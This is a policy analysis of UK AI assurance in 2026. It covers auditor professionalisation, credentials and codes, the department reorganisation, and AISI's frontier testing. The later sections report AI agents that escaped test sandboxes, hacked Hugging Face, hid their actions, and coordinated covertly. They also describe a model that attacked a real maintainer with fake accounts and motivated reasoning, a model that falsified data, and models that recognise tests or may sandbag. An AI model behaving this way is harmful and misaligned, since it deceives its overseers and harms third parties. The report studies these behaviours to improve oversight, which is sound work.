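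The consortium also has to decide whether the profession includes people who check their own employer's AI. The roadmap was about third parties, but most people in the government's 2024 count of the assurance workforce probably worked for AI developers. Admitting in-house staff would make the profession much larger and give newcomers more places to train. It would also complicate the code of ethics, because an employee can be honest and thorough without being independent of their employer. Internal auditors in large companies reduce this problem by reporting to a committee of the board instead of to the managers they examine. The code could include a similar rule.

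### The evidence on auditors' skills

The main evidence available to the consortium on skills is the Alan Turing Institute's research on AI auditors, but the government's roadmap summarises the findings in only six short points, without a sample size or an account of the method. The roadmap also mentions a roundtable with assurance providers on the skills that auditors need, which may have been part of the same research. If so, the findings reflect what firms say they look for, and nobody has tested which skills lead to better audits. The government also chose auditing as an example of a wider field, so the findings may not apply to people who do red teaming or open-ended risk assessment.

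The findings are still plausible. The most useful is the distinction between governance auditors and technical assessors, because someone could be excellent at one job and unable to do the other. At the company that sells software for ranking job applicants, a governance auditor would want to know whether the head of product has the authority to stop a release, and must be able to press a director who gives a vague answer. A technical assessor has to decide how many test applications to use and whether a gap in scores could be due to chance.

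The institute also found no clear and accessible route into either. The skills that auditors need appear in occupational standards, the official job descriptions on which English apprenticeships are based. But those standards do not explicitly mention AI assurance or audit, or set out the combination of skills the work requires. Courses in data science, cyber security, software engineering and internal audit may each teach some of these skills. A newcomer therefore has to find an assurance firm that will train them, and smaller firms told the government that they already struggle to attract and keep suitable staff.

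A skills framework can help with this problem. If most of the parts exist, the framework has to specify which ones an AI auditor needs and in what depth. A university or training company could then build a course around it, which is much less work than inventing a discipline from nothing. But a framework that only records what employers currently want would also leave out skills that employers have overlooked.

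### How to divide up the work

Other organisations have already described this kind of work and divide it in different ways. SFIA, a skills framework for digital jobs, is likely to be influential because BCS intends to draw on its SFIA work in the consortium. SFIA divides assurance into three layers, in which engineers build controls into a system, governance staff set expectations and evaluate risks, and independent auditors assess whether the arrangements are adequate. SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for AI Assurance* defines one governance role as challenging the people who deliver a system without taking over the engineering or the audit.

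SFIA also distinguishes the skills a person uses in a job from literacy, which is what they must understand to do it credibly. On this view, an auditor needs enough technical understanding to question the engineers closely but is not responsible for running the system.

At a discussion reported by ICAEW, Cari Miller of the Center for Inclusive Change, a US organisation, sorted assurance skills into three categories by what the assurer examines. Oversight covers an organisation's policies and processes. Performance covers the system's accuracy and robustness, and often involves a lot of mathematics. Design covers how the system works, including the flow of data. Her first two categories are close to the Turing Institute's governance and technical roles.

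SFIA's layers describe how close a person is to the system, while Miller and the Turing Institute describe what that person examines. The consortium's framework needs both. The hiring company's own tester may have the same technical skills as an outside tester but lacks the outsider's independence, and two equally independent auditors may differ in whether they can run a bias test. If the framework followed SFIA's layers alone, it might treat "independent auditor" as a single occupation and hide this difference in skills, which is the distinction that matters most to a client.

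It is still undecided whether people should qualify to assure AI in general or AI in a particular industry. Participants at a 2023 roundtable debated this, according to ICAEW's *The necessary foundations for good AI assurance* (2023). The Turing Institute's finding that every auditor needs specialist knowledge of a sector supports separate qualifications. But the profession is small, so an exam for auditors of recruitment software might attract only a few dozen candidates a year.

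*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, contains a structure that could solve this. Auditors would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add endorsements in particular specialities. People without accreditation could still take part in limited roles, such as technical analysis. For example, someone with the basic qualification and an endorsement in recruitment might lead an audit of the hiring tool, while a statistician without accreditation analyses the scores. Including unaccredited people is important because many of those who are best at finding flaws in AI systems are researchers with little reason to join a professional body.

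### What an auditor can already hold

Many certificates exist, but few are for people who test AI systems. The UK government named several certificates in the roadmap but did not describe what their exams cover. The table includes these and some others. For most, the title and intended audience are the best guide to what the holder has had to learn.

| Credential | Intended holder | What it is evidence of |
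|---|---|---|
| PECB's lead auditor certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 | People who lead audits of AI management systems | Ability to audit a company's procedures |
| AI governance certificate from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) | People responsible for governing AI | Knowledge of AI governance |
| BCS Foundation Certificate in the Ethical Build of AI | People who design and develop AI software | Knowledge of responsible development |
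| Chartered IT Professional, with recognition of AI expertise | IT professionals | Ability to build and work with AI competently and ethically |
| Alliance for Data Science Professionals certification | Data scientists | Competence in data science |
| *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* course | Internal auditors | Training in auditing an employer's own AI |
| BABL AI's AI & Algorithm Auditor Certification | Auditors of algorithms | Training in auditing algorithms |

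Only the last two titles refer directly to auditing AI or algorithms. One is a course for internal auditors, who are not third parties, and the other comes from a private company, BABL AI. *BABL AI Featured in techUK's Landmark Report on the Responsible AI Profession* (Werner, 2025) presents the company's inclusion in a techUK report as recognition, but a mention in a trade association's report is weak evidence of an exam's quality. PECB's certificate has the strongest independent backing because of its UKAS accreditation.

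The employer that wants someone to check a hiring tool could combine some of these. A team with a data scientist from the Alliance's scheme and a certified lead auditor would have much of the expertise required, but it would also need someone who knows discrimination law. None of the titles proves that the holder can find a fault in a working system. An examiner could test that fairly directly by giving candidates software with a known bias and seeing who detects it. This would cost more to run than a written exam, and the consortium would have to decide whether the extra cost is worth it for a profession of this size, though it probably is for technical assessors.

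### What a voluntary code can enforce

BCS wants the voluntary code to set standards for behaviour, independence and accountability, and thinks people will probably show that they meet them by joining a professional register. Its outline does not explain how the register would work, but applicants would probably have to submit their qualifications, describe their experience and agree to follow the code.

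The hardest decision about admission is how to treat people who already do the work. Admitting anyone with a few years' experience would mean certifying some poor auditors in the first year, who would be difficult to remove later, while requiring qualifications that barely exist would leave the register almost empty. techUK (2025) urged professional bodies to recognise several routes to expertise and to put current practitioners at the centre of the discussion. This is sensible for a field with no standard training, but assessors will have to rely more on their own judgement because they cannot simply check for a particular diploma.

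Complaints may be an even bigger difficulty. Suppose a registered auditor approves the hiring tool without testing for disability bias. The disabled applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects have the best reason to complain, but they will probably never see the audit report. The company has seen it, but has little reason to object to a favourable result. A former colleague of the auditor might come forward, but a confidentiality agreement could stop them from handing over evidence. A disciplinary panel can demand the auditor's working papers if the register's rules allow it, but it has no power over the company. The system would therefore deal better with auditors who upset their clients than with those who are too lenient, although lenient auditors do more damage to public trust.

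The code could reduce this problem by setting requirements that a panel can check from the report alone. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a paper on audits of whether AI systems stay reliable in difficult conditions, lists seven kinds of expertise that such an audit may need, from statistics to law. If the team lacks one that it needs, the report should state how this limits the conclusions. A similar rule would suit the code. The auditor who ignored disability would then have to either admit the gap in the report, where the employer buying the tool could see it, or break the code in a way that is easy to prove.

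A panel also has to know whom to hold responsible. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on auditing AI systems and their parts, found that 65.5% of the documents described audits in which several roles share oversight, with an average of three auditor roles per document. Most often, authors used the word "auditor" without stating the person's position, qualifications or skills, and left responsibility for the outcome implicit. If a lawyer, a statistician and a governance auditor each signed off part of the hiring audit, each could plausibly blame another for missing the bias. The simplest remedy is for the code to require a named lead who is responsible for the whole report, as in a company's financial audit.

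The panel's most severe penalty is removal from the register. An AI auditor who was removed would lose a title but could still work, unlike a dentist. The effect would depend on how many clients insist on a registered auditor. If one in ten does, an expelled auditor could still work for the other nine. The government could make removal more serious by accepting only registered auditors for its own contracts, but it has not committed to doing so.

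Clients can also give the code legal force by writing it into their contracts with auditors, so that they could sue an auditor who broke it. This would not require legislation, but it would protect only the client, not the job applicants. Even an unenforceable code has some use, because it gives an honest auditor a respectable reason to refuse when a client asks for a softer report.

Such an auditor would still face legal risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the possibility that a company could sue an auditor over good-faith findings that damaged its sales or share price. A code can require its members to be candid, but it cannot protect them from such a claim. The threat would be greatest for individual auditors and small firms, because defending a claim is expensive even for an auditor who wins.

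BCS wants to go beyond a voluntary scheme and has recommended that the government require AI practitioners to register, ideally with chartered status. To show why professional standards matter in technology, it has cited the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted branch managers using evidence from faulty accounting software. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a speech in which BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, compared AI assurance with medicine, law, architecture and engineering. The comparison with medicine and law makes a voluntary code look stronger than it is, because those professions can stop people from practising. Horizon is a difficult example for the same reason, since an engineer who had signed a code would have had a duty to speak up but much less to fear from losing a voluntary registration than from losing a job.

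### Progress by December 2026

In September 2026 techUK reported that work was under way on the code and the skills framework. Its conference on 28 September included a session to test the "emerging" framework against practitioners' experience, so some version of it presumably existed by then. The programme also listed a discussion of how to reach professional certification, starting with AI auditing. It is unclear whether the consortium had shown outsiders a full draft of the code or the framework, or held a formal consultation, by early December, about halfway through its first year.

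In the meantime the IAPP, which sells the AI governance certificate in the table, released its own framework on 30 September. According to Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, the association used its annual surveys from 2023 to 2026 and job profiles that it collected between January and July 2026. It sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. A single category for assurance is too coarse for the consortium's purposes, and the association does not expect to match its profiles to formal standards or courses until the market matures.

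Still, the IAPP's framework is international and already available. An employer that has based its job descriptions on it may not want to rewrite them for a British framework a year later. The two need not conflict, since Casovan credits the UK government's roadmap and research by techUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the IAPP framework's sources. The consortium could adopt the IAPP's account of the neighbouring jobs and concentrate on the differences between kinds of assurer, which the IAPP covers only briefly.

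In the programme for its *Digital Ethics Summit 2026* (2026), held on 2 December, the trade association techUK counted the consortium among the institutions it had called for over the past decade. But it also listed "whether AI assurance is the answer to building trust and confidence" among the questions for the day.

### Whether BCS should run the profession

The case for BCS is mostly practical. It already awards chartered status to IT professionals and runs a separate register for technicians, and BCS's *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community* notes that every member signs its code of conduct. BCS can adapt what it has, whereas a new organisation would have to recruit assessors, write procedures and persuade employers that its title meant something. Its members also seem to want this. In a survey that Logan described, four out of five said they would like recognised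 ethical training or certification in AI. But they would hold the certificates themselves, and the survey does not show that clients would pay more for a certified auditor.

The case against is that BCS is not neutral about the outcome. It favoured registration before the consortium existed, and would presumably collect the fees if it ran the register. At the launch, Gunn said the group's duty was to create a profession whose members would ultimately hold "world-class registrations and certifications", which partly answers a question that one of the workstreams is supposed to explore. BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* adds that the consortium will advocate for the profession and its adoption. Advocacy is in tension with setting entry standards, because a body that promotes the profession wants a large register and so has a reason to admit people it should turn away.

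Neighbouring professions may design the entry requirements around their own qualifications. This is a greater risk than the usual worry about professional bodies, that established practitioners will set high requirements to keep out competitors, because AI assurance firms have no seats of their own among the core members. CQI's chief executive wants AI assurance "anchored in established quality management principles", and BCS would naturally think first of computing qualifications. Both have a point, but between them they could produce a register that a management system auditor with an IT background can join easily, while a social scientist who studies how recruiters actually use a tool's scores would find it hard to qualify.

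*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that an oversight body for auditors have diverse sources of funding and many board members from outside both the AI industry and the auditing industry. The consortium partly meets the membership condition, since Hall is an academic and the Ada Lovelace Institute belongs to neither industry. Lara Groves, who represented the institute at the launch, knows from her interviews for *Going pro?* how much the field disagrees. BCS's descriptions of the consortium give no budget, so it is hard to judge how much the work depends on BCS's money.

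BCS is a reasonable choice to lead the first year. It would be a riskier choice as the only permanent gatekeeper, but the work seems to be heading that way. techUK has complained that AI assurance has no professional body to set and uphold standards, and the government's own model, the UK Cyber Security Council, is a separate organisation. But a new body would struggle to pay for itself, and the government has not announced any money for one. If specialist assurance firms employ about 4,500 people and a third of them paid £150 a year for membership, the income would be £225,000, enough for a handful of staff.

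The more likely result is a register that BCS runs, with auditing as its first specialism and chartered status as the senior grade. BCS could probably add assurance to Chartered IT Professional status quite quickly, because that status already recognises AI expertise. It would have to change the assessment, though, which currently covers building and working with AI. Someone can be good at that without knowing how to check another person's system.

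The Alliance for Data Science Professionals offers a better model. It brings several professional bodies, including BCS, together around common standards for data scientists. Under a similar scheme for AI assurance, ICAEW could admit accountants, CQI quality specialists and BCS technologists, provided they all passed the same assessment and answered to the same disciplinary panel. This would take longer to negotiate than a register within BCS, but it would prevent any single profession from writing the entry rules to suit its own members.

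## July to December 2026: the department is abolished and frontier testing moves to the centre

Andy Burnham's new government announced the abolition of DSIT on 21 July 2026, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The three-year-old department had written the roadmap, awarded the contract for the Centre for AI Measurement and convened the consortium.

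Ministers split DSIT's work three ways, although some accounts describe the change as a merger with the Department for Business and Trade. Most of the AI policy went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The table is based on the official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, except for two details about the business and culture departments, which come from *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026).

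| Responsibility | New home |
|---|---|
| AI strategy | Cabinet Office, with a new AI Taskforce close to the prime minister |
| AISI | Cabinet Office |
| AI adoption in the public sector | Cabinet Office |
| Science and innovation | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), the renamed business department |
| AI adoption and preparedness, and emerging technologies | BIST, according to Ball |
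| Government Digital Service | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |
| The government's AI incubator | DCMS, according to Ball |
| AI assurance | Not mentioned in the fact sheet |

The Cabinet Office is responsible for AI adoption in the public sector, so BIST is presumably responsible for adoption by private companies. Kanishka Narayan, previously DSIT's junior minister for AI, became a minister of state in both departments, with the right to attend Cabinet.

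### Who owns the roadmap now

It is unclear which department has inherited the roadmap, the consortium and the £11 million fund. In the week of the reshuffle, Claire Penketh, head of policy development at BCS, wrote that BCS was "awaiting official confirmation" of where the consortium would sit.

BIST is the more natural home for assurance policy. Its predecessor already ran accreditation policy, and a plan to grow a market of private firms suits a business ministry. The Cabinet Office has a case because it now has AI strategy and AISI. The choice matters because DSIT's assurance team and AISI, though distant from each other, were under one secretary of state who could tell them to work together. If assurance has gone to BIST, two departments now have to agree to that. Narayan might be able to arrange it because he works in both, though he heads neither.

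The government website now marks the roadmap as a paper of the previous government, which records who published it and does not mean that ministers have dropped the policy. The consortium and the National Physical Laboratory kept working through the autumn, and in November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still treated the roadmap and the fund as live, without naming a department in charge of either. It is unclear whether any minister in the new government has reaffirmed the plan. Neither Narayan's statement to Parliament on AI in September nor Downing Street's announcement on AI safety in November mentions it. Both were about frontier models and security, which suggests that ministers' attention was on those subjects, but the omission is only weak evidence that they have lost interest in the plan.

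The reorganisation probably slowed work down. Ball quotes a digital policy consultant who, a week after the change, had given up on getting any work done before September or October "while everyone shuffles the deckchairs". But the reorganisation cannot explain all the delays to the assurance plans, because the government had promised to open the fund to applicants in the spring, when DSIT still existed and Burnham was not yet prime minister.

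### More weight or less focus

Supporters of the new arrangement say it gives AI a higher rank in government. Penketh quotes Bill Mitchell, a BCS fellow, who called a cabinet-level minister for AI "an overdue recognition" of the technology's importance across government. Mitchell also wanted a government-wide focus on professionalising AI assurance, and warned of disruption to AI governance. Ball quotes Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government think tank, who listed low morale, perpetual restructuring and slow progress among DSIT's problems.

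The institute itself took the opposite view. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, argues that the department had just got through the disruption of being set up and could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy. Three departments with wider briefs will find that harder. The AI minister has responsibilities in two of them, and neither contains the Government Digital Service. Ball questions how much of the AI work Narayan will oversee day to day.

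Ball and Dunlop also draw different lessons from the Government Digital Service, which began in the Cabinet Office in 2011. Ball credits its early success to the Cabinet Office's power to coerce reluctant departments. Dunlop says it struggled to transform public services from there. Both can be right, since putting websites online is easier than changing how a ministry works, but the example does not prove that being at the centre of government is enough.

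Events since July suggest that each side was right about a different part of AI policy. Frontier testing gained influence. AISI wrote to the prime minister on 29 November, and he read parts of its letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. AI assurance remains a minor policy, but it has moved from a department devoted to technology to one with many other responsibilities, and it is unclear which department that is. A consortium that needs its code of ethics put into public contracts, for example, no longer has an obvious minister to ask.

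### The summer's escaped agents

According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), AI agents escaped their testing environment and reached the internet during an internal evaluation at OpenAI in July. They hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took steps to conceal what they had done.

Anthropic and AISI reported incidents of their own that summer. Narayan described the group of cases to Parliament on 7 September (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). In one, agents used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through a channel they were not meant to have. Some tried to get real people to act for them, for instance by uploading malicious code.

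Narayan attributed much of this to the test conditions. All the incidents arose in testing or development environments, and in some cases developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told that they were in a simulation and continued to operate on that assumption after they reached the real internet. He said that existing security practice, with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

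That is only partly reassuring, because if known precautions would have worked, some of the most expert organisations in the field failed to take them. Narayan also told Parliament that the affected organisations had all met their jurisdictions' cyber security standards. As with the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an organisation can meet a recognised standard and still be unprepared for what a capable model does.

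AISI's own incident complicates the case for having more outsiders test frontier models. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. After detecting the problem, it stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and it is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. A private assurance firm running the same kind of test would need similar containment, which would be expensive for a small company. Neither the accreditation rules for certifying AI management systems nor the announced plans for the profession cover such containment.

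### The committee's letter

On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face incident. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what the incident meant for the UK's safety framework, whether the rules for reporting such incidents were adequate, and how confident the government was in developers' testing before release. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

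Onwurah also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* that the roadmap built on, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic but intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to this. The government's case for third-party assurance depends on people trusting that those who judge AI have no stake in it, so it needs to be careful about conflicts of interest in its own appointments.

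She asked for a reply by 18 September. It is unclear how Narayan answered the letter. His statement to Parliament, three days after the letter, covered some of the same issues, but he did not present it as a reply or say whether voluntary commitments were enough. He announced that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. That team would deal with agents after they escape, while independent testing is meant to find the problem earlier.

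### Seventeen days without early access

AISI's testing before release depends on the goodwill of developers and, as became clear in September, of the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

The request was only for a delay, but a delay can defeat the purpose of AISI's testing, which is to let the developer fix what AISI finds before the model is released. If a company releases a model as soon as the American review ends, AISI gets it at the same time as everyone else, including people who want to misuse it. It is unclear how many models AISI missed in those 17 days, and the number may be small. The larger problem is that AISI can no longer assume it will see the next model early.

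Parliament could give AISI a legal right to see models, but this would not remove the pressure from Washington. An American developer could find itself with a legal duty in London and a contrary request from its own government. The UK's best source of leverage would be access to its market. It could, for example, forbid the sale of any model that AISI had not tested, but British businesses might then get new models later than their competitors.

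The episode also shows how vulnerable a private assurance firm would be to losing access to models. AISI lost access for over a fortnight despite having government backing and three years of working relationships with the laboratories. A British company contracted to test a frontier model would have neither that backing nor those relationships.

### Parliament's list of gaps

A second Commons committee, which oversees BIST, opened an inquiry into AI on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Members then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before hearing from AISI and officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

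Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI but finds that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It lists ten gaps, including that the UK has no statutory power to obtain models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release.

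The committee's most useful point is that AISI "is not a regulator", so a developer does not have to act when AISI's assessment of a model is less favourable than its own. Better access would not solve this. A financial auditor can refuse to sign the accounts, and investors will notice. An evaluator of a frontier model has no comparable sanction unless the law or the evaluator's customers provide one.

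The committee wants several measures introduced together, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety. It also thinks the UK could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance, much as CDEI hoped in 2021. Progress towards that has been slow for frontier models, partly because of the gaps the committee lists. Verifiers have little to sell without a right of access.

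A third committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, looked at AI law more broadly in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. It called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. It also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often in a worse position to identify risks. Those organisations are the main customers for AI assurance, but they cannot show an assurer the internal workings of a model they rent.

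### The letters of 29 and 30 November

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted in Self (2026), in *Burnham*).

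The last warning affects how often checks are needed. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor visits once a year. If a developer's models can change greatly between visits, and the signs appear only afterwards, annual checks will often be out of date. Someone would have to follow the developer's work more or less continuously.

Burnham read from the letter when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees, on 30 November. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that he was making his own comment when he said that AI capable of improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", although The Straits Times attributes the remark to AISI.

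Burnham proposed four principles for international agreement. People must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", must be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from people who would misuse it. He published a separate letter to the committee the same day, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

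The proposal for independent checks is the closest Burnham has come to addressing third-party assurance. Embedding experts would suit the continuous monitoring that seems necessary given AISI's warning, but it would also strain the experts' independence, because someone who works beside a developer's staff every day may come to share their assumptions. Banking supervisors have long faced the same problem, and one common remedy is to rotate people regularly.

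His government's immediate offer was more limited. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham offered AI companies AISI's expertise "to support them with independent evaluation of their AI models". Companies can decline the offer. The announcement gives no role to private assurance firms, UKAS or the consortium. AISI will also publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement does not explain how this will fit with the work of BSI, which normally represents the UK in writing international standards.

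Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, pointed out at the hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company. Burnham replied that his principles drew on conversations with the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought intervention was needed. His answer did not settle whether an independent expert could publish a finding that the company wanted to keep private. If the expert could not publish, even full access would give the public little more assurance than the company's own word.

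Government funding has also shifted towards frontier risk. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much of this is for testing, but even a tenth would be £50 million, more than four times the assurance fund. Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It could decide who is responsible for the assurance roadmap if the question is put on its agenda.

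### The prospects for a law

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, and it made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that July. Rough reported in October 2026 that the government had introduced no such legislation. The closest measure was a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not yet used that power.

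Ministers have changed their language more than their plans. In April 2026, an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied in writing that, for nearly all AI, regulation should apply where people use it. That approach suits hiring software, where the harm depends on how an employer uses it, but it works badly for a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has started using it. By 23 September, in a letter to Byrne, Narayan was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit him to any of them.

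The bill the government promised to pass on 30 November is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health and energy, extends them to data centres, and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. A hospital hit by an escaped agent might well have to report the incident, but the agent's developer would not obviously have the same duty. The government's description of the bill mentions no power for AISI to demand a model for testing.

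Burnham seems to want an international agreement first. He hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, though he acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November. There is a reasonable case for this order, since most frontier developers are in the United States and China and a British law would reach them only indirectly. But the White House's request in September showed how quickly voluntary cooperation between friendly governments can fail, and a G20 agreement would probably be looser than that cooperation was.

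A British law on frontier AI is more likely than it was at the start of 2026. Two Commons committees have pressed the issue, and the prime minister has endorsed independent checks on developers. But ministers had announced no bill by early December, and consultation, drafting and debate usually take well over a year, so AISI will probably have to rely on developers' consent throughout 2027.

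## Whether the plans reach alignment assessment of frontier models

AISI already assesses frontier models for alignment, and its published reports are detailed enough to show what a private firm would need to do the same work. The most revealing report is about Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that attacked a stranger's software project during an AISI security test in July 2026.

### How AISI investigated Mythos 5

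AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a specified target. The model went beyond that target and attempted a supply-chain attack, hiding malicious code in software that the target might use. It submitted a malicious change to an open-source project, created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. In its reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas" in the exercise, but the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

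*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real, and restarted the model with a simulator in place of the internet. They also stopped some runs to ask the model whether the attack would harm a real person.

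After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would, but it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for AI assistants as evidence, although many human programmers keep such files. The bad arguments all supported the conclusion that let it finish the task, a pattern Järviniemi and colleagues call "motivated reasoning".

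The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four, including Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in at most 1% of runs.

The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's apparent rapid progress came from better behaviour or from its newer models becoming better at recognising tests. Those models suspected much more often that the exercise was an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs.

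### Three assessments of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its safety report for the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), concludes that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

By contrast, in AISI's own test, reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found that Astra got as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, against 6% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. They deliberately made the exercises difficult. In the exercises, earlier attempts had failed, and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. The researchers also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block hacking, to see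 what the model itself would do.

In the ten scenarios that provoked Astra most, it asked for permission first in 82% of runs and got an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of runs. AISI then added an instruction that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to four of 49.

OpenAI and AISI can both be right, since routine coding rarely gives a model any reason to attack a stranger. But which model looks better depends on the scenarios tested, and OpenAI and AISI chose different ones. OpenAI's system card reports the improvement in its opening summary and AISI's less flattering test results later.

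The third assessment came from Apollo Research, a private evaluator that Cavanaugh and Camilleri count as part of the UK's assurance industry. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and could read the model's reasoning at high volume for two of them. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 runs out of 10,000. Sol had done so in 36 out of 100. But Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the testing was short and the model so often suspected it was being tested.

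### Models that recognise tests

Astra voiced that suspicion in 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. This alone can't explain the drop in falsified data. Even if Astra falsified no data in the half of runs where it voiced suspicion, its falsification rate in the other half would be about 0.3%, still far below Sol's 36%. Suspicion that the model does not write down is a bigger worry.

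That is harder to rule out for Astra than for older models. AISI found that Astra could obey instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could also solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. OpenAI itself tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and concluded that OpenAI probably could not catch this reliably.

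Testers can try to make their simulations more convincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes how researchers recreated the working environment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, by intercepting the messages it sends. They asked models to tell simulated sessions from AISI staff's real ones. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the simulated task gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, models still noticed something suspicious, because real users seldom ask for anything so sensitive.

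That study found no sabotage by any of four models from 2025. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but the researchers checked a sample and judged all of those to be false alarms. They warn that their scenarios could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of getting away with it.

A model that recognises a simulation can also look worse than it is, since attacking an imaginary person harms nobody. By November, Astra was stating in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously anyway, because Mythos 5 also claimed, wrongly, that its target was simulated. This seems right, but it means that a bad result is more informative than a good one, which is a problem for a profession whose clients will mostly be paying for good results.

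### What an assessor needs

AISI's researchers could read the full reasoning of the models in the Mythos 5 study and run them without safeguards against hacking. A few could also read unredacted records of the incident. The researchers did not have details of how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped the model finish its tasks, whether or not the reasoning was true, but they could not test this.

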